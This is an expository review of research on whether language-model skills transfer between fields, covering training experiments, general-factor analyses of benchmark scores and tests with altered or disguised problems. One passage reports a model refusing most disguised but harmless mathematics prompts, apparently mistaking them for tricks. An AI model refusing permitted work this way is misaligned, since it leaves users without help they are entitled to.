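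Part of Smith's suspicion was reasonable. OpenAI did train on requests people typed into its public test page, so one of Smith's questions could have entered a later training set, where it would have been one example among tens of thousands.

### Expert data work in 2025 and 2026

Companies have since spent much more on professional knowledge, especially for work that no program can check, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement. 科技迷M reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like. Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and offered poets up to $150 an hour and dermatologists up to $250.

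CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports demand for specialists including musicians, litigators and air traffic controllers. Robin Palmer, a Hollywood screenwriter, told CBS News that she spends 30 hours a week training a chatbot, checking structure, characters and transitions as if it were a student. bianet's *Humans in the machine* says that other contractors write difficult requests and evaluate a model's reasoning. Professionals also break their jobs into step-by-step tasks, according to Business Report's *How today’s AI trainers could be tomorrow’s displaced workers*. Specialists did much the same for MYCIN, but their steps became rules rather than training material.

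Some people correct a model's individual answers. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist who worked on the chatbot Grok describes tracing how it reached its answers and correcting facts it had made up.

These reports describe the work, but none measures how much work like Palmer's improved a model's scenes. Contractors sign non-disclosure agreements, and Katya never learned whose model the project was for. AI companies' spending shows that they expect data from each field to help, but they might expect that even if most of a model's skill carried over from elsewhere and only the professional polish was missing.

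### What mathematics training does to other skills

Transfer experiments measure the effect directly by training a model in one field and testing it in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train two copies to imitate solutions written by a larger model, keeping only solutions with correct final answers. They trained another copy by reinforcement learning on the same problems, rewarding each correct final answer. They then gave all the copies four tests in each of three groups. The table shows average scores in percent.

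| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating solutions with long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitating solutions without it | 32.3 | 45.2 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The published table has 60.0 where this one has 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

The non-reasoning tests cover conversation, common sense, following instructions and recognising false statements. Imitation cut the average score on these tests by a third or more, while reinforcement learning raised it by 7.5 points, although both kinds of training used only mathematics.

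The middle column probably overstates transfer. Most of the improvement there comes from one planning test, on which the base model scored 10.7% and every trained copy scored at least 65%. Because every copy improved so much, the gain may come more from learning to answer in the expected form than from better planning. On a programming test in the same group, which gives a cleaner comparison, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9% or 23.5%.

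Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published models, using an index of transfer:

index = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently scored higher on the index than those trained by imitation. But the index divides by the gain in mathematics, so a very small gain can inflate the score. In the experiment on Qwen3-14B, the copy trained to imitate short solutions scored 741.5 for other reasoning, against 79.6 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning, mainly because the first copy had hardly improved at mathematics.

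Reinforcement learning may preserve more of the model's existing abilities because it strengthens answers that the model could already produce, whereas imitation pulls the model towards another model's wording. The next-token probabilities moved much further from the base model's after imitation than after reinforcement learning, which fits this explanation. A measure of shifts inside the network fits it less well, because on the non-reasoning tests the shifts were similar (38.2 after imitating long reasoning and 36.9 after reinforcement learning) although the scores were 21.1 and 53.2.

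*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) later found a similar difference in a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The model's scores on four other mathematics tests improved only with reinforcement learning. On the counterexample task, the largest relative gain, from 0.23 to 0.46, was in real analysis, the branch with the fewest training examples.

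Reinforcement learning can weaken skills it does not target. InstructGPT became worse at some tests of reading comprehension and at translating French until OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of a model on mathematics problems of all difficulties and another mostly on hard ones. The second copy scored about six points higher on competition mathematics, but it scored 73.1% on a test of simple programming, compared with 82.3% for the first.

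### Which fields help one another

Cheng and colleagues took 3,000 examples from each of their six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables, and simulation (predicting a program's output without running it). They trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-weight model on each field and another copy on all six, then repeated the experiment with a 32-billion-weight model.

Training in almost any field improved scores in mathematics, code and science, but scores in logic, simulation and tables improved much less unless the model had trained on those fields. Within a field, training in other fields raised scores on easy tests more than on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base model had already learned a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so a little training in any field was enough to bring that knowledge out. This is plausible, but they did not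 test it by varying the pretraining text.

The copy trained on all six fields did about as well in each field as the specialist copy, and sometimes better, which shows that these fields could share one set of weights without much interference. The comparison doesn't show that variety is better than quantity, because the combined copy was trained on six times as many examples in total.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on smaller models with 1,000 questions per field. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, although simulation had seemed to need its own training. The models and data differed from those in the earlier comparison, so whether a field needs its own training probably depends on what the model has already learned. Training on mathematics raised simulation scores by only 5.0 points, and mathematics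 was among the least helpful fields overall, even though developers rely on it most. Training on all six fields together gave better results in every field than training on any single one.

Yang and colleagues also estimated transfer from the training updates themselves. Let *g*ᵢ be the gradient for field *i*, the direction in which changing the weights raises that field's loss fastest. Training moves the weights a small distance η the opposite way, which changes the loss on field *j* by about

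−η (*g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ).

If the gradients for two fields point in similar directions, a training step on one field also helps the other. If they are at right angles, the step has no effect on the other field, and if they point in opposite directions, the step harms it. A training schedule that favoured well-aligned fields raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points over other schedules, which suggests that some of what the model learns is common to several fields. However, the measured alignments were all small, which could be because most of each update concerned only its own field or because the gradients were noisy.

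Conflicts between fields are common enough that developers build tools to reduce them. *CARE-RL* trains a model on following instructions, then on conversation, then on mathematics. It records the direction in which each stage moved the weights and weakens later updates that would reverse it.

### From checkable work to fiction

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between fields with checkable answers and open-ended conversation. The researchers trained a base model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 requests at a time, varying the subject of the requests and the source of the reward. The table shows some of the results in percent. Arena-Hard is a test of open-ended requests in which a language model judges which answer is better.

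| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Imitating mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 62.2 | 25.5 |
| Reinforcement on mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Reinforcement on mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Reinforcement on conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Practice on mathematics improved conversation less than practice on conversation did, producing 71% as much gain on Arena-Hard and only 45% as much on AlpacaEval. But a model that had practised only conversation, and never saw a reference answer, did nearly as well on mathematics as the one that had practised mathematics.

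Practice in conversation and practice in mathematics probably both brought out mathematical skill that the base model already had, since conversation is unlikely to teach a model as much mathematics as mathematics itself does. Yin and colleagues found that the first 1,000 requests produced most of the gains in mathematics and code, while the gains in conversation kept growing with more data. Better formatting explains little of the improvement in mathematics, where reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%.

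The closest evidence on fiction, as distinct from conversation, comes from *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), in which Bhaskar, Ye and Chen tested several models on creative writing and scored them from 0 to 100. Four models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics scored between 40 and 68, while four that Bhaskar and colleagues had trained on everyday requests, with a reward model, scored between 66 and 84. The researchers conclude that mathematics training transfers poorly to writing.

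Bhaskar and colleagues' figures are less discouraging for one pair of models. Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, scored 37 to 39 on the writing test. It scored 53.2 after another group's reinforcement learning on mathematics, and 54.0 after their reinforcement learning on everyday requests. The two groups used different methods, and both models may have gained mostly by learning to answer a request instead of continuing the text. Even so, there is little evidence here that training on mathematics was worse for fiction than training on conversation.

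The higher scores came largely from imitation. Before reinforcement learning, Bhaskar and colleagues trained most of their models to imitate Google's Gemini's answers to 6,000 varied requests. Imitation alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the writing test to between 62 and 70, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, where every example was a mathematics solution, imitation had damaged general skills. The breadth of the examples therefore seems to matter as well as the method.

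Other researchers train models directly on fiction writing. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) uses a reward model made for storytelling, and *Writer-R1* (2026) uses rubrics for open-ended writing. None of the transfer experiments included music.

### Separate skills or something shared

These results could mean that companies build broad competence one field at a time. Evidence for this includes the zebra puzzles, the extra gain in conversation from practising conversation, and NVIDIA's olympiad system, which depended on thousands of contest problems. The results could also mean that training in many fields builds ability that the fields share. Mathematics practice raised programming scores by 11 points in one experiment and 24 in another, which could not have happened if the fields were entirely separate.

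Transfer can also come from activating separate skills that the model had already learned in pretraining. Cheng and colleagues tested for this by letting models try each problem many times and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. On competition mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, so training had mostly raised the likelihood of solutions that the base model could already find. On zebra puzzles the trained models stayed ahead, which suggests that they had learned something new. The trained 32-billion-parameter model also stayed ahead of its base model in mathematics, so the pattern depends on model size.

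If training in many fields builds a general skill, it should help with tasks outside all of them. Cheng and colleagues tested this on instruction following and on LiveBench, a mixed test. At 7 billion weights, their six-field model scored 35.8% on instruction following and 18.6% on LiveBench, slightly below a model trained mostly on science questions (39.6% and 19.8%). At 32 billion weights, it scored 34.3% on LiveBench, about six points above two models trained on mathematics, but only matched the better of them on instruction following. These results are weak evidence of a general skill, particularly since LiveBench includes mathematics and programming.

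The experiments fit a mixed account in which pretraining supplies most of the breadth, a modest amount of practice in almost any field makes much of it usable, and unfamiliar or exacting work needs its own training. They used models with at most 32 billion weights, and the largest models available may transfer more skill between fields. They also didn't vary the pretraining. To find out how much skill at writing scenes can come from other fields, researchers would have to pretrain a model on text with every screenplay removed, train it normally in everything else, and then ask it to write a scene.

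## Why scores in different fields rise together

On leaderboards, a model that beats its rivals in one field usually beats them in others too. These rankings include the largest models, which the transfer experiments left out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

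Scores in different fields would rise together if one ability served many fields, or if developers improved many separate skills at the same time.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks use different scales, so analysts standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A model with 1.5 in the coding column scored 1.5 standard deviations above the average model on coding.

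Principal component analysis summarises the columns by weighted sums. A model's score on the first principal component is

*G* = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … + *v*ₖ*z*ₖ,

where the *z*s are its standardised scores on *k* benchmarks and the *v*s are weights whose squares add up to 1. The method picks the weights that make *G* vary as much as possible from model to model. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Factor analysis, a close relative, first sets aside the part of each benchmark's variation that no other benchmark shares. When one component or factor is much larger than the rest and all its weights are positive, researchers call it a general factor.

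If every pair of benchmarks had the same positive correlation *r*, the weights would all be equal, and the first component's share of the total variance would be

[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*.

If 12 benchmarks are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), each principal component explains 1/12 of the variance, or about 8%. If their average correlation is 0.73, the first component explains about 75%. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of reporting a high average correlation, and we shouldn't count the two as separate evidence.

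In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied these methods to the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, counting each model at each reasoning setting as a separate configuration. The average correlation was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variance, close to what the formula gives. To see how many components were more than noise, Zhu compared them with components from random tables of the same size. In units of one benchmark's variance, the first component was 9.53, far above the threshold of 1.79 from the random tables. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so only the first was more than noise by this test.

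Zhu's scores come from a leaderboard whose operator runs every model in the same harness, so the pattern can't come from companies having built better scaffolds for each field.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the high correlations to give each model a single number. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and can compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests they did take. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. For a model with capability *C* and a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope α,

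expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point.

The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model with an index of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI, α(*C* − *D*) is 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%. On WeirdML it is about 0.37, which gives 59%. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

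*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that estimated capability rises in a straight line over time, although the method uses no dates. One number evidently summarises much of the change in models. But the formula has no term for a model's strength in a given field, so the index cannot be used to detect separate abilities. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index even if it is very capable in its field.

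### One factor, two or three

Researchers who let the data determine the number of factors have found different numbers. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, borrowed the method from psychology. In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that children's results in unrelated school subjects correlated, and he attributed this to a single trait, *g*, or general intelligence. Ilić analysed 1,232 language models from one leaderboard and 88 from another and found a single factor that explained 85% of the variance in both.

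Some of Ilić's choices made a high figure more likely. The first leaderboard offered 60 tests, and Ilić dropped more than half because too many models did no better than guessing on them. Most of the rest were multiple-choice exams from a single collection. The models also ranged from 1 million to 180 billion weights, and a very small model will do worse than a very large one on almost anything.

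In 2024 Ilić and Gilles Gignac removed many near-duplicate models and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests. The general factor's share fell to 66%, still above the 40% to 50% usual in tests of people. They had expected four narrower abilities beneath it, such as reasoning and reading, but the data did not fit that structure. They found only one narrower ability, a mixture of knowledge and reading.

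In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on a more varied set of 27 tasks and settled on three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next token). Together these accounted for 82% of the variance. The three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, which is unsurprising with so few models, and the factors were correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51.

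Burnell and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). This is unsurprising for models trained to answer requests, but it is hard to explain with a single ability, which could not go up and down at once.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined benchmarks created since 2023. The first principal component accounted for about half the variance in scores, with similar positive weights on tests of science, programming and mathematics. The second, which was of borderline statistical significance, had positive weights on tasks such as operating a computer and negative weights on understanding video and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude, which is why it was named "Claudiness", and the five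 that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

The ADeLe Team, researchers who promote a different way of testing models, give two reasons why these analyses disagree. First, the population of models keeps changing, and an analysis can find a factor only for an ability in which the models differ. An analysis of today's models would probably not find a factor for writing grammatical English, although earlier models differed in it. Second, the benchmarks cover too narrow a range of abilities. Epoch's, for example, mostly tested reasoning and mathematics.

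TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, shows how much the factors found depend on the choice of tests and models. In Ilić's data, it was the main test behind a possible second factor, which Ilić rejected as unlikely to appear again. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions and found a factor dominated by TruthfulQA. However, the analysts chose to use three factors because this made the results stable and easy to interpret.

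ADeLe avoids the problem by defining 18 abilities in advance, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. Annotations record how much of each ability a question demands, and a model's results on many questions give a profile of its abilities. The profiles can predict which questions in an unfamiliar task a model will get right. If we pick one question that the model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong, the method gives the first a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the profiles contain useful detail, but it doesn't show that a model has 18 separate abilities, because the researchers chose the list.

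The ADeLe Team also compared what 14 benchmarks are meant to measure with what their questions require. The best match was 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero. Some correlations between fields may therefore arise because tests with different names require many of the same things. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from an analysis in which one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 popular benchmarks.

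### How the factor changed over time

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collects published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and analyses them by period. The table covers the models with scores on all four of these tests: general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and short programs (HumanEval).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
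|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, scores in different fields rose together in 2023 because every company was mainly building larger models of the same kind. From September 2024, models trained to reason at length pulled ahead on hard problems without a matching lead in general knowledge.

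That is plausible, but the last row covers only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. A simpler explanation for the fall may be that the leading models were close to the maximum on some of these tests by late 2024, and small differences between strong models correlate less than the large ones between weak and strong models. When Krakauer added the models one by one in order of release and kept the earlier ones, the first component never fell below 90%.

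Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores of 19 models on five tests and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were now negative, and the average was −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But subtracting a component with nearly equal weights makes each model's remainders add up to about zero, so a model above zero on one test must be below zero on another. With five tests whose remainders vary equally, this alone produces an average correlation of −1/4, so the average is not evidence of specialisation. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions (0.59), or school mathematics and short programs (0.53).

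### High correlations from many separate skills

Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of *g*. Psychometric *g* is a statistical property of a table of scores, its first principal component. Psychological *g* is a single capacity that causes the scores, and we can't establish that it exists from the scores alone. Dhar and colleagues, who would measure generality instead, call belief in such a capacity "realism".

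Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many unrelated causes could produce the pattern Spearman had found. Suppose there are *N* independent skills, each with a variance of 1 across models, and each test uses any given skill with probability *p*. A model's score on a test is the sum of its levels in the skills the test uses.

A test uses about *pN* skills, so its scores have a variance of about *pN*. Two tests have about *p*²*N* skills in common. Their covariance equals that number, since a skill that only one of them uses contributes nothing. The correlation is therefore

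*r* = *p*²*N* / √(*pN* × *pN*) = *p*.

With 100 skills and *p* = 0.73, each test uses about 73 skills and any two tests share about 53. Their expected correlation is 53/73, or about 0.73, so Epoch's median correlation could arise without any single ability. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) shows that if two tests draw on different fractions of the skills, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the expected correlation is √(*p*₁*p*₂).

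A law exam and a programming test share little subject matter, but both may require a model to understand a long question, keep track of several conditions, notice an exception and answer in the right format. Scores on the two tests could therefore rise together even if models learned each of those skills separately.

The skills don't have to be equally important. In *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*, McFarland (2012) generated scores for 2,000 imaginary test-takers on ten tests, using eight independent abilities with random weights. The average correlation between tests was zero when each ability helped on some tests as often as it hurt on others, and 0.72 when each ability usually worked in the same direction across the tests. In the second case, a standard component analysis found one factor in 90 of 100 simulations and two in the other ten, even though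 eight abilities had produced the scores.

Correlations alone cannot settle which account is right. *Measuring mental capacity* calls Thomson's and Spearman's models statistically indistinguishable, though they imply very different things about how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) makes the same point about correlations and suggests looking for a difference in the geometry of the scores instead.

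Tredoux thinks that Thomson's model supports Spearman's view more than Thomson admitted. Shared skills raise the correlation between test scores only if each is useful on many different tests, so Tredoux regards them as small parts of general ability. The model also leaves out how a mind would divide a problem among its skills and combine the results, and Tredoux argues that this coordination must be part of general intelligence.

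The first objection matters for the patchwork view, which implies a small *p*. If each test drew on a tenth of the skills, the correlation would be only 0.1. To get 0.73, each test has to use nearly three-quarters of the skills on which models differ, and a model with such widely useful skills is already fairly general. Thomson's model therefore undermines the inference to a single ability, but it gives little support to the idea that each field has its own skills, so the patchwork view needs another explanation for the high correlations.

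### Size, date and training for everything at once

Scores in different fields could rise together because of a common cause, such as the developer's budget. A company with more money can buy more screenplays and more programming exercises to train its model on, and the model will do better at both screenwriting and programming even if neither kind of training helps the other. If two tests share no skills, but the budget accounts for a fraction *q* of the variation in each and the rest is unrelated, the correlation between the tests is *q*.

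The Claudiness post describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, one ability underlies many seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The author took the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

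That evidence comes from 2024 and 2025 models. Claude Mythos 5.1's success on ArXivMath suggests that the gap has since closed. This fits either explanation, because Anthropic could have improved a general ability or added more training in mathematics.

Researchers can test whether a common cause, such as model size or release date, explains why scores rise together. They predict each score from that factor, subtract the prediction, and check whether the remainders still correlate.

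Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, controlled for model size across 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained part of the agreement but left much of it unexplained. Kearns considers the first factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance, largely a stand-in for size. When Kearns's preferred statistical model took account of size, two large factors replaced it, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. However, this model also converted the scores to a scale that stretches differences near the top and bottom. The same conversion without a term for size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so most of the change came from the conversion and not from separating size from ability.

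Scores also still rise together after adjusting for release date. In Krakauer's data on five tests, subtracting the time trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Zhu's estimate for the first factor fell from 74.5% to 59.6% of the shared variance, but the uncertainty range for that 15-point drop ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Adjusting for date may also remove too much, because newer models really are better. Models could have general ability even if they all gained it at the same time.

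These adjustments show that size and date cannot explain all of the correlation. Other common causes remain possible, because two models of the same size and date can differ greatly in data quality and post-training spending. A common cause is also compatible with general ability. A larger model may do better in many fields because size gives it a better general method of reasoning, or because it has room for more separate skills.

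Tests of creative work are largely missing from these tables. Ilić's tests were nearly all questions with a known answer, and so were the five at the centre of Krakauer's analysis. Eight of Zhu's twelve benchmarks covered academic knowledge, scientific programming, finding information in long texts and following instructions. The percentages therefore don't show how much skill in music or screenwriting depends on the same general factor.

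### Predicting a test that was left out

A general factor could be useful even if nobody knew its cause, as long as it predicted results that weren't used to calculate it. Psychologists treat this as part of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to. According to Kearns, two tests of mathematics should agree with each other, and they should also agree more with each other than either does with a history quiz. If mathematics scores correlate equally with scores on every other test, they are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

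Zhu applied this to four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, including GDPval, a set of tasks from many professions. The four did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had set in advance. Zhu then hid each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks.

| Information used for the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% |
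| Average score on the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 81% |

The 77% figure is the best evidence here that the general factor reflects more than a model's release date. A model's average on the other tests predicted its professional work much better than its age and scale did. The three factors predicted it slightly better than the average, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. However, this advantage appeared only with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, and reversed with decision-tree methods. The average therefore leaves out some real information, but not much. The three factors also improved predictions for the other benchmarks, so the missing information is not specific to paid work.

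Zhu's test was easier than predicting an entirely new field, because the eleven benchmarks included the other three on paid work. Zhu says hiding all four at once would be a stricter test, but the study did not do this.

Kearns made the prediction harder in a different way, by fitting it on the weaker 80% of results for each of the 19 reasoning tasks and using it to predict the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 with model size alone, 1.47 with principal components from the other tasks, and 1.16 with Kearns's own model, though the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Results on other tasks therefore contain a lot of information about a language model that its size does not.

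Someone choosing a model for a new kind of office work can reasonably start with its general score. But even if that score predicts performance well, this does not show whether Spearman's explanation or Thomson's is right. Thomson's model also predicts a correlation of *p* if the new benchmark draws on the same pool of skills as the old ones. The same correlation would appear in the contingent world if developers had also trained for the new benchmark's subject.

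A benchmark on something unusual would be more informative, as the Claudiness post suggests, because developers would not have trained for it. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Adding creative work to the table would be easier. Researchers could ask fifty models for short melodies in text notation, have musicians rate them without knowing which model wrote which, and see how well the models' scores in mathematics, law and programming predict the ratings.

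## Unfamiliar tasks and evidence from inside the network

Scores in different fields can rise together whether a model has one general ability or many separate skills learned from broad training, so telling the two apart requires other evidence. Some researchers give models tasks that their training is unlikely to have covered, while others examine the computation inside the network.

### A familiar task with one rule changed

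Addition in base nine works like ordinary addition, except that a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 35 and 46, we start with the right-hand column, where 5 + 6 is eleven, or one nine and two left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. The left-hand column is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 82. Someone who understands carrying needs only to hear the new rule, while someone who has memorised thousands of ordinary sums will probably give the ordinary answer, 81.

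*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on altered tasks of this kind. The models did substantially worse on these than on the familiar versions, even when they reasoned in writing first. GPT-4 usually passed a separate check of whether it understood the changed rule, so misreading the question doesn't explain its lower scores. In most cases the models still did better than guessing, which suggests that part of their skill carried over.

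Other number bases later became easy for stronger models. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in a small test of other bases, and randomly changing the symbols made no difference. But an altered task loses its value as a test once it is well known, because developers can train on it.

The best-known tests of this type use school mathematics. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 problems from the GSM8K collection into templates. A template fixes the steps of the solution and leaves the names and numbers open (*LPDS*, 2026). For example, in one template Maya might buy *x* boxes of *y* pencils and give away *z* of the pencils, so the answer is always *xy* − *z*. Every model did worse when only the numbers changed. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't, such as a remark that two of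 the boxes were smaller, cut accuracy by up to 65%.

A year later, *MathRobust-LV* (2025) found that every model it tested still scored lower on these templates than on GSM8K. Some versions of the templates add one or two reasoning steps, so part of the drop on those versions comes from harder problems.

The size of a drop needs careful reading. Suppose a model can recite the answers to a fraction *m* of the published problems and solves any other problem with probability *a*. It scores *m* + (1 − *m*)*a* on the originals and *a* on the altered versions, so the gap is

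*m*(1 − *a*).

A model that has memorised the answers to half the original problems, and solves 95% of all others, would score only 2.5 points higher on the originals than on new problems. A small gap between the two scores therefore doesn't show that a model has memorised nothing. The 95% score on new problems is better evidence, because it shows that the model can solve most problems without memorised answers.

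### Altered problems in 2026

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, each at several strengths, to the same 100 problems. The stronger models mostly handled changes in wording and format. Irrelevant sentences, which had caused much trouble in 2024, made performance collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from that year.

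A code interpreter doesn't necessarily help with such changes. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a method that had the model write a program for each problem was the least robust of those tested. The interpreter does the arithmetic correctly, but the answer will still be wrong if the model misunderstood the problem when it wrote the program.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues made much stranger changes in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026). They disguised problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the words, mixing two problems together letter by letter, or writing the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompts explained the disguise where necessary, and anyone could undo it with pen and paper.

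| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

The figure for Claude is weak evidence about its mathematical ability, because Claude refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety training led it to mistake the disguised prompts for attempts to trick it.

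They conclude that the open models' reasoning is tied to the usual way of presenting a problem. The scores only partly support this. A model reads tokens rather than letters, so a disguise that breaks words apart may stop it from reading the problem, even if it could do the mathematics. Undoing the disguise also uses tokens, and answers that reached the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong. GPT-5.4 can clearly follow unfamiliar instructions for reading a text, but this test doesn't measure how well it solves unfamiliar problems. The disguises left the numbers and answers unchanged, and the problems came from 2024 and 2025, so a model that had memorised one could decode the text and recite the answer.

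*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of frontier models losing accuracy on olympiad problems after changes such as moving the same mathematics to a different setting. These are selected examples, so they show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

Smaller models show clearer signs of recitation. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) posed questions whose premises contradicted known facts to two models trained by reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion weights, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion. In their written reasoning, the models often used the real fact instead of the stated premise.

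In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) produced brittle and reliable versions of the same skill by changing only how they wrote the training examples. They taught two very small models to find a route through a branching diagram. When the worked solutions ran from the start, the first step was a choice between two branches with no stated reason for it. The models learned to choose by accidental cues, so rewording the question without changing its meaning could change their choice. When the solutions ran backwards from the target, there was no choice to make, and the models became nearly perfect. A model can therefore learn a narrow rule because of how people present a task, even when it is able to learn a general method.

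### Games without instructions

Altered problems still resemble their originals. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, uses small video games that its designers tried to make unlike any existing game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of ten people solved all its levels the first time they saw it.

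The score depends on how quickly a player learns. If a good human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the model needs *a*, the model scores

(*h*/*a*)²

for that level, up to a cap slightly above the human standard. Twice as many actions earn 25%, and ten times as many earn 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level counts as zero.

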